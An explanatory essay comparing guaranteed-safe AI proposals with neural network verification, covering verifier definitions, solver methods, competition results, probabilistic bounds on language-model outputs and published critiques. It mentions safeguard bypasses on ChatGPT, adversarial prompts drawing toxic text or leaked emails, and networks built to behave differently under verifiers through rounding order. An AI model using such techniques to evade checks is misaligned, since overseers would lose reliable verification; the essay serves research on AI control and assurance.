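# Guaranteed-safe AI and neural network verification: which objections apply to which

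## What does guaranteed-safe AI propose to check?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe through mathematical proof or calculated limits on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. In each proposal, a procedure called a verifier checks an AI system against a mathematical statement of what counts as safe, using a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI can affect. The result is a quantitative guarantee that, within the model, an unsafe outcome never happens or its probability stays below some number.

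Several of the seventeen authors already had their own research programmes. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple credit the Bletchley summit on AI safety with showing them how similar their plans were. They shared a low opinion of testing as the main evidence of safety. Developers mostly judge a new AI model by asking it questions and by having skilled users, known as red-teamers, try to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can reveal faults, but they don't show what the system would do on inputs that weren't tested. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

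If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in the conditions of the test. If human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, the old record no longer supports that estimate. The hope behind guaranteed-safe AI is to write such assumptions down and then prove something from them. The idea now has some official standing, with a heading for "guaranteed safety by design" in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

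### Formal verification in plain words

Guaranteed-safe AI takes its notion of proof from formal verification, a branch of computer science. Engineers test a program by running it on some inputs, but they formally verify it by proving that a stated property holds for every input, or for every sequence of events that the program could go through. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the example of a program whose parts take turns locking shared resources. The property to prove is that the program never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state in which every part is waiting for another. Computer scientists write "the system M satisfies the property P" as M ⊨ P.

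Few systems run in isolation, so the formula usually includes another term. In E, M ⊨ P, E describes the system's surroundings. For code that drives a printer, E might be a model of the operating system. For a self-driving car, it would have to cover traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure in the same terms. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a particular run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also support a "yes" with a certificate, which a much smaller and simpler program can check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in the physical world, says that such guarantees are precise but hold only relative to the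 specification and the model of the system.

Four further terms come up constantly in the debate.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "yes" when the property fails. It is complete if it also returns "yes" whenever the property holds. Safety depends on soundness, because a false "yes" could hurt people. A sound but incomplete verifier will reject some systems that have the property, which is inconvenient and may be expensive.

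The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to models. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, however vague. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, gives the example of a model from which one can deduce only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction is imprecise but can still be true. A model that was also complete would imply everything that is true of the system, but no safety argument needs that much.

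Nondeterminism is the main device for leaving parts of a model unspecified in a disciplined way. A modeller who does not know how a pedestrian will move could assign probabilities to the possible movements, but the probabilities might be wrong. The modeller could instead list the possible movements without probabilities, and the verifier must then establish the property for every movement on the list. ("Nondeterministic" here means that the choice stays open, although in everyday speech it often means "random".) Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way, since a model of people that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to a general AI. A model can also combine the two approaches, using probabilities where there is good data and lists without probabilities where there is not.

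A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. So if no behaviour the model allows breaks the property, no real behaviour breaks it. A behaviour that does break the property in the model may be a real danger, or it may be something the real system can't do.

Conservative checks can raise false alarms. The same essay on critiques describes a hypothetical check on synthetic DNA that tests only whether any protein a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people, and there is no need to simulate a human body. But the check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Seshia and colleagues expected a worse version of this problem in city driving, where an over-approximate model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless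 in practice.

### The three components, and a water tank

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically what could happen in the world after each output of the AI. The safety specification states mathematically which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves, bounds or estimates how far the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the older scheme, the world model corresponds to E, the specification to P, and the AI (with whatever surrounds it) to M. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that this arrangement is new, and they trace it to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

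To illustrate the parts, suppose an AI controls the inflow to a water tank. At each step it reads the level h and chooses an inflow a from 0 to 10 units. Consumers then draw off an amount d, which can be anything from 2 to 6 units and isn't known in advance. The next level is h + a − d. The tank starts with between 10 and 90 units, and the level must stay in that range.

The world model here is the rule h + a − d together with the range for d. It is nondeterministic because it assigns no probabilities to the demands in that range. The safety specification is that the level stays between 10 and 90 at every step. The verifier is any procedure that establishes that a given method for choosing the value of a meets the specification for every possible sequence of demands. None of the three includes how the AI chooses a, so the AI could use a line of arithmetic or a network with a trillion parameters.

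The example also shows why the authors want claims about outcomes in the world as well as claims about a network's output. Suppose a trained network sets the inflow. From the network alone, one could prove that its output always lies between 0 and 10, and that a small error in the reading never changes the output by much. A network that outputs 10 for every reading passes both tests, but the tank overflows because the level rises by at least 4 units at every step. Ruling out that network requires the rule connecting inflow to level, which describes the tank rather than the network.

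Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, that specifications that mention only a system's inputs and outputs cannot express physical safety of any kind. They can define adversarial robustness, the property that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer. With a world model, a specification can refer to events in the environment, and in principle to things that no sensor records. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome.

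How much of the world the model must cover depends on the application. Of the eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, the most modest is translating code from one programming language to another. Its world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The most ambitious application is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, with a world model of "complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes". All eight use the same three-part scheme, but filling it in is far harder for some than for others, so an objection that defeats the climate agent may not apply to the code translator.

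### The definition

Definition 3.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a guaranteed-safe system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. There may be one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. The definition adds three criteria:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
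- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee (one that becomes exact only in the limit of unlimited computation) or "other comparable assurance".
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and conservatively over-approximates them where feasible.

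Appendix B restates this in symbols. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of states of the world and O the set of observations. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X.

- A policy is a function π : (O × A)⋆ × O → Δ(A). It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. In the tank, it turns past readings and inflows into the next inflow.
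- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For each state and action it returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and what state the world is in next. The outer set is where nondeterminism enters. For the tank, m returns one distribution for each demand between 2 and 6, and each of them puts all its weight on the single level h + a − d.
- A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. A natural score for the tank is the lowest probability, over all possible runs of demand, that the level stays between 10 and 90.
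- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model and computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of values, so an answer such as "somewhere between 0.999 and 1" is legitimate.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is then the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that the verifier's output falls in a permissible set. For the tank, one might require a score of exactly 1.

In the notation, the specification ψ takes both the policy and the world model m as arguments. A condition on a network's outputs alone, such as robustness, is therefore a special case in which the value of ψ does not depend on m. So the framework can express the kind of claim that network verification checks, though such claims are not its main aim.

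"Computes or estimates" is also weaker than a reader might expect from the word "guaranteed". The appendix even permits a verifier that never finishes and keeps issuing better estimates. (As printed, the condition on those estimates makes them wider as time passes. The inclusion sign seems to point the wrong way, because the sentence before it speaks of increasing accuracy.)

The formal definition omits the third criterion, that the world model cover every relevant effect. Nothing in ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ refers to the real world, so a system can satisfy the definition even if m is badly wrong. If real demand on the tank sometimes reached 8, every statement in the formalism would still be true. The link between the guarantee and the real world depends on the third criterion, which is stated only in prose, and much of the serious criticism of the proposal concerns whether anyone can meet it.

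### Weak and strong versions of each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible forms of each component by how much safety each form would provide if successfully built.

| Component | Low on the scale | Further up | Near or at the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
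| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: a text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |

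Only verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. Level 10 is level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check. The authors do not think formal proofs need to be that short, since a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow, so people have to trust only the checker.

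*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the difference between these grades of guarantee with examples. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never operate at the same time. A sound bound might establish that there is at most a 1% chance of a component exceeding 15°C during its operation. A proof of convergence establishes only that the estimate would become a firm bound if the computation ran long enough, and gives little indication of how far off the estimate is now. Definition 3.1 accepts proofs of convergence, which sit at levels 6 and 7, even though they do not count as strong on the authors' own scale. Dalrymple's programme plan aimed at levels 7 to 9. A critic who takes "guaranteed" to mean only "proved with certainty" is therefore using a stricter meaning than the definition requires.

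Oddly, the top level of the world-model scale, level 5, means having no world model at all and proving that the specification holds in every possible world. This is a reasonable requirement for a piece of cryptography, but a robot has no hope of meeting it. The paper also places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with its definitions of the levels. The tank's model is hand-written and anyone can audit it in a minute, but nobody has derived it from physics, so by those definitions it belongs nearer level 3. The scale is best treated as a rough ordering. One system may also combine several levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and much looser ones of the people around it.

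Level 7 marks the end of the specification scale, and no part of the plan depends on reaching it. Level 3 specifications include keeping the contents of a tank between two heights and never letting a DNA synthesiser produce certain listed pathogens.

### The proposals in the family

The members share the three components and disagree about nearly everything else, including what sort of program should end up running.

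Seshia and colleagues stay closest to ordinary formal methods. They ask what has to change when some parts of a system have learned their behaviour from data. They would specify how the whole system should behave, without giving the learned part an exact specification of its own. For a car, it is easy to state the requirement "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" without specifying the network that recognises the objects. They also want the system to monitor the proof's assumptions about its surroundings while it runs.

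Dalrymple's plan relies on advanced AI to do much of the work. AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models, and a formally verified proof checker would check the certificates. The working AI then acts through a gatekeeper, which lets an output reach the world only if it passes the check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the plan as a programme, now funded with £59 million, but has since changed the programme's direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected, and it now funds general tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the main application. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million once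 meant for training AI models has gone to these tools. Dalrymple stays on as technical adviser. Formal verification has already done well in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio) proposes an AI that keeps track of many hypotheses about how the world works, instead of relying on one world model. The AI weights each hypothesis by how well it explains the data and how simple it is. Before an action goes ahead, the system searches for any plausible hypothesis under which the action would cause major harm, and rejects the action if it finds one. The correct hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so an action that passes a complete search is safe. Neural networks would approximate this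 search, and the guarantee would approach a true upper bound on risk as computing power grows.

Russell's contribution concerns the specification. In the version that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a human and an AI play a cooperative game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI therefore has a reason to ask questions, watch the human and accept correction. One would try to prove that the AI benefits the human, whatever the human turns out to want. The proof would require a world model that includes some account of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

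Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go furthest in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want software that carries a proof of its own compliance, and hardware that runs only such software. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. But the powerful systems finally deployed would generally not be neural networks, because Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification.

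## What does neural network verification prove, and how large a network can it handle?

Tegmark and Omohundro's remark about messy language models concerns neural network verification, which starts from a trained network and proves that its outputs meet a given condition for every input in a given set. It requires only the network's weights, the input set and the condition, not a world model. By late 2026, the best tools could answer narrow questions of this kind, usually within minutes, about image classifiers with a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in one case 138 million. For language models, the results are partial even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

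### A network small enough to check by hand

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in one line. The network is a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)).

In practice it searches X for a counterexample, and it has proved the property if it can show that none exists.

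Most research has been on a property called local robustness. The verifier takes an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and checks whether every image within a distance ε of x₀ gets the same label. If ε = 1/255, these are all the images in which no colour value differs from the original by more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

To see how a proof works, take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is their sum:

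- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −1 and 1, so both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't prove the property, even though it is true. The output could reach 2 only if both differences were 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other, but the ranges don't include that relationship.

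We can now split the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. Using only ranges, we needed the split to prove the bound of 1.5.

### Exact solvers and the aircraft networks

The split worked because a ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero. Call a unit undecided if its input could still be positive or negative. Once the verifier fixes the sign for every undecided unit, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming settles that case quickly. But k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases and 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The example above has two units and therefore four combinations, but two of these are impossible because the units' inputs can't both be positive or both be negative.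 A practical verifier has to rule out many impossible combinations at once.

Two kinds of general-purpose solver can organise the search. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. It treats each ReLU as an either-or: either the input is positive and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is 0. A mixed-integer solver expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, somewhere between l < 0 and u > 0, and h is its output, the constraints are

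h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting a to 0 forces h to equal 0. Both approaches are complete, given enough time.

Verification can take an enormous amount of time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can take exponential time. The proof converts any logical formula of a standard type, called 3-SAT, into a network and a property, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The result applies to the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify.

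Katz and colleagues designed their solver to avoid splitting into cases for every ReLU. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into cases only when the same unit has needed five repairs. Often, after splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could eliminate all the remaining ReLUs.

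The Reluplex paper tested its verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes in five numbers (such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

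The realistic properties took longer. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant, slow intruders, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's output contradicted the original table, an error that simulations had suggested. These results concern the networks' advice. Whether aircraft that follow it stay apart also depends on how they move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

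### Bounds first, cases later

Newer verifiers delay splitting as long as possible and try to bound the output directly. The hand-worked example computed its ranges with the simplest such method, interval bound propagation. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the lower bound on y is W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the upper bound is W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This takes little compute, but the bounds get loose quickly as the network gets deeper.

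A method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by carrying linear formulas in the original inputs through the network. For an undecided ReLU, it replaces the bent function with one straight line above it and another below. The upper line is

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and leaves y ≤ 1. CROWN therefore proves the property without a split, because its formulas keep the connection between the two units that the ranges lost. In larger networks the straight lines also leave some slack. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

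These methods are sound but incomplete, so the verifier returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Branch and bound makes the procedure complete again. It splits the unsettled problem into parts, either by the sign of one undecided unit or by dividing the input set, and computes tighter bounds for each part. Once the bounds prove the property for one part, the verifier can drop that part without checking each combination of signs inside it. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can bound thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, which has made a large practical difference.

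According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the processor's memory limits how large a network can be verified in practice. In one of their tests, bounding a network with a single very wide hidden layer took 27 gigabytes, though the network's main weight matrix fills only 4. Dividing the work between two processors halved the peak memory use, but this doesn't solve the problem for branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes for each neuron use more memory than the weights.

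### What the 2026 competition measured

Researchers have compared their verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eleven teams entered the latest round (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Tools earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

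The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the question sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
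| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all refuted |
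| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks took days of computing in 2017 but are now easy, and three tools solved every question about them. In the rest of the table, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it and left more than a third of the transformer questions open. It also solved 20 of 21 questions about image generators that have up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers to vary. Difficulty seems to depend more on how much the inputs can vary, how many units stay undecided as a result, and which functions the network uses.

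The solved shares aren't success rates on typical questions either, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes questions that basic CROWN could answer. The transformer benchmark also excludes every case in which a standard attack had found a counterexample.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included six image classifiers trained this way. One of them correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), while ordinary classifiers label well over 90% correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of the images as both correctly labeled and robust to changes of 2/255. For a related network and changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on networks trained to be easier to verify, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second time limit.

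Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers catch false refutations easily by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a false "proved" is usually discovered only if another tool finds a real counterexample. This makes it hard to judge the result from a tool called ACT, which reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. That is far more than the winner could prove, but ACT made ten errors on other questions, and the transformer set has hardly any known counterexamples that could expose an error. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require certificates for "proved" answers, as Dalrymple's plan for guaranteed-safe AI does.

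The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions in the main track without an error. A team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. This modestly supports Dalrymple's expectation that AI can take over much of the work of verification.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other and use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Unlike ReLU, these operations cannot be split into a finite set of linear cases. To make the competition's vision transformers manageable, their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. Methods are improving. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026)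 derived tighter bounds that verify many cases earlier methods could not, and the advantage over those methods grew with network depth.

The competition includes a language benchmark, but the network to be verified is a classifier with 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and nobody verifies that model.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied verification to individual layers of GPT-2. Interpretability researchers often explain a model using a simpler stand-in network, trained to imitate one layer with units that people can label. The paper computed sound upper limits on how far each layer's stand-in can stray from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms, and found that the stand-ins were less faithful in later layers. Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model",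 Ladner and Althoff could not push the whole set of altered sentences through the network from the start. They instead built each layer's input set from the values that individual altered sentences produced there, so the single-layer results do not amount to a proof about GPT-2 as a whole.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text shift very slightly. For shifts of up to 0.002, the method confirmed this in 40% of cases. The method relies on a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 confirmed 54% of cases, and a factor of 2 eliminated the unsound confirmations in all 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Choosing a factor because errors stopped appearing in tests is sensible engineering,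 but it means the result is not strictly a proof.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, handled models with 4 to 70 billion parameters by changing what they verify. They fix a single prompt and bound the probability that the model gives an acceptable response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER explores the most probable branches first, and a separate program, called the oracle, judges each finished response. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the unacceptable ones 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is unexplored, so the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.60 and 0.85. These bounds are sound whenever the search stops. This corresponds to level 8 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers.

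BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, with responses capped at 16 or 32 tokens. In one test, Wadhwa and colleagues used 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B. They certified that the chance of a toxic response exceeds 10% for 279 of the prompts and doesn't for one. The other 20 were undecided. Model size is a minor obstacle because BEAVER uses only the model's output probabilities and doesn't analyze its weights. The serious obstacle is response length, since the number of plausible responses grows very fast with each extra token. A result for one prompt also doesn't guarantee the same result if a word in the prompt changes.

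### Proofs and statistical certificates

To draw conclusions about a large collection of adversarial prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts from it at random, ran BEAVER on each and applied standard statistics. In their privacy test, they counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10% probability of giving out an email address from the leaked Enron archive. They found with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection are risky.

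This is a statistical certificate, which people easily confuse with a proof. Like a failure rate estimated from a million test miles, it holds only while future inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker will instead look for the rare inputs that the sample missed. A verifier's proof covers every input in its set, including those.

At the scale of language models, most guarantees are statistical or concern something other than the network. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) surveys them: filters with certified behaviour against some adversarial prompts, statistical guarantees over collections of prompts, and monitors that enforce explicit rules while the system runs. These can be very useful, but none proves a worst-case claim about the transformer's own computation. Even in VNN-COMP, some entrants report results they haven't proved. SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output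 and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its makers call such answers "high-confidence but unsound", and it got two of the 21 questions about image generators wrong.

### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors add long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

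Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network that actually runs, and argue that practical soundness is much harder to achieve. A smaller version of the problem arises in VNN-COMP, where the verdict on a counterexample very close to the boundary can depend on which software runs the network, so the organisers specified one version for everyone.

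*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, calls a model with a few billion parameters "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle, and dismisses conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real ones as "completely irrelevant". The competition results and the work on GPT-2 support the claim about size, at least for worst-case proofs about the weights. The claim about floating-point numbers seems too strong. Rounding can't overturn a proof that leaves a margin larger than any rounding error the hardware could produce. Most trained networks also don't contain a hidden switch. But someone who doesn't trust the source of the network has more reason to worry, and guaranteed-safe AI is meant for cases where people don't trust the AI.

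### Conditions nobody can write

A verifier needs a condition on the network's output numbers, and better hardware and algorithms would not remove this limit. Such a condition is easy to write for ACAS Xu, because each of the five outputs is the score of one advisory, so "never advise clear of conflict" translates into an inequality between scores. GPT-2 outputs 50,257 numbers, one for each token that could come next. A verifier could try to prove that one token always scores lower than another. But whether a response is harmless depends on the whole text, who reads it and what they do with it, and nobody knows how to express that as inequalities between token scores. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

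So researchers use substitutes. In the BEAVER toxicity test, a response counts as toxic if a trained classifier called Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5. The bounds are sound for that definition, but the classifier's errors carry over to them. Defining the input set is similarly difficult. In the competition's language questions, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them to points with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box that contains those points. A proof then covers every point in the box, but many of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box.

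## Who has read one as the other, and what in the proposal invites it?

The results on language models count against guaranteed-safe AI only if the proof has to be about the network itself. A reader who assumes that it does could dismiss the proposal on the grounds that it calls for proofs about advanced AI, advanced AI systems are huge neural networks, and nobody can prove much about huge networks. Few critics have made this argument in writing, and the one who comes closest, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, was arguing against something else.

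In a 2006 paper on the straw man fallacy, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished misstating an opponent's view from choosing its weakest version. A critic who chooses the weakest version refutes something that somebody actually holds, but then treats the whole side as refuted, including people with better versions.

### Hatfield-Dodds on model weights

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds responds to three separate reasons people give for using formal verification in AI safety, and remarks that models of a few billion parameters are far too big for verification tools. The first reason is the hope of proving things about a trained model directly. He replies that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", and he doesn't attribute the hope to any particular paper.

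Hatfield-Dodds turns to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* only after that, as an example of a different, "higher level" kind of proposal. He lists the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, and objects that someone would still have to show that the world model matches reality. His third argument is about replacing general AI with verified software tools. So anyone who cites the talk to show that guaranteed-safe AI fails because networks are too big is combining two arguments that he made separately.

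He is also unlikely to have misunderstood the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements, and he later wrote in an online comment that he had attended the workshop where they drafted the paper and had been offered co-authorship.

Two of the paper's authors have nevertheless answered the argument about weights as if he had aimed it at them. In a footnote to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, largely agrees about the weights but replies that the approach seeks guarantees about the formal world model, not about large AI models. The world model might include small neural networks, but none close in size to the models that worry people in AI safety. Ammann therefore considers the argument "not centrally relevant".

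The footnote is a little too short to be clear, because a guarantee about the world model alone would not cover what the AI does. Ammann seems to mean that we can use the world model to check an action the AI proposes without knowing how the AI chose it. In the water tank example, the world model is just the rule h + a − d and the range of possible demands. If the level is 50 and the AI proposes an inflow of 4, the next level must lie between 48 and 52, so no permitted demand could take it outside the range from 10 to 90.

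Steve Omohundro is more explicit in a comment under Ammann's essay. He points out that researchers do verify simpler networks and recommends a textbook on how they do it. He agrees that verification "isn't likely to be practical" for transformers, and says this is why he and his co-authors focus on gatekeepers. A language model can then do any computation, as long as it gives the gatekeeper a proof along with its solution.

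That is a clear statement of Omohundro's own position. It is a rather generous description of the 2024 paper, because the paper's clearest passage about approving outputs comes near the end, in a comparison with older ideas for confining a powerful AI.

### Where the misreading does appear

Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, last edited in January 2026, clearly treats guaranteed-safe AI as neural network verification. Its machine-written summary compares the size of the networks that current tools can verify with the much larger size of frontier models, and presents a low estimate of the approach's chances as the result. That inference depends on the premise that someone has to verify the frontier model's network, so in Talisse and Aikin's terms, the entry misstates the view.

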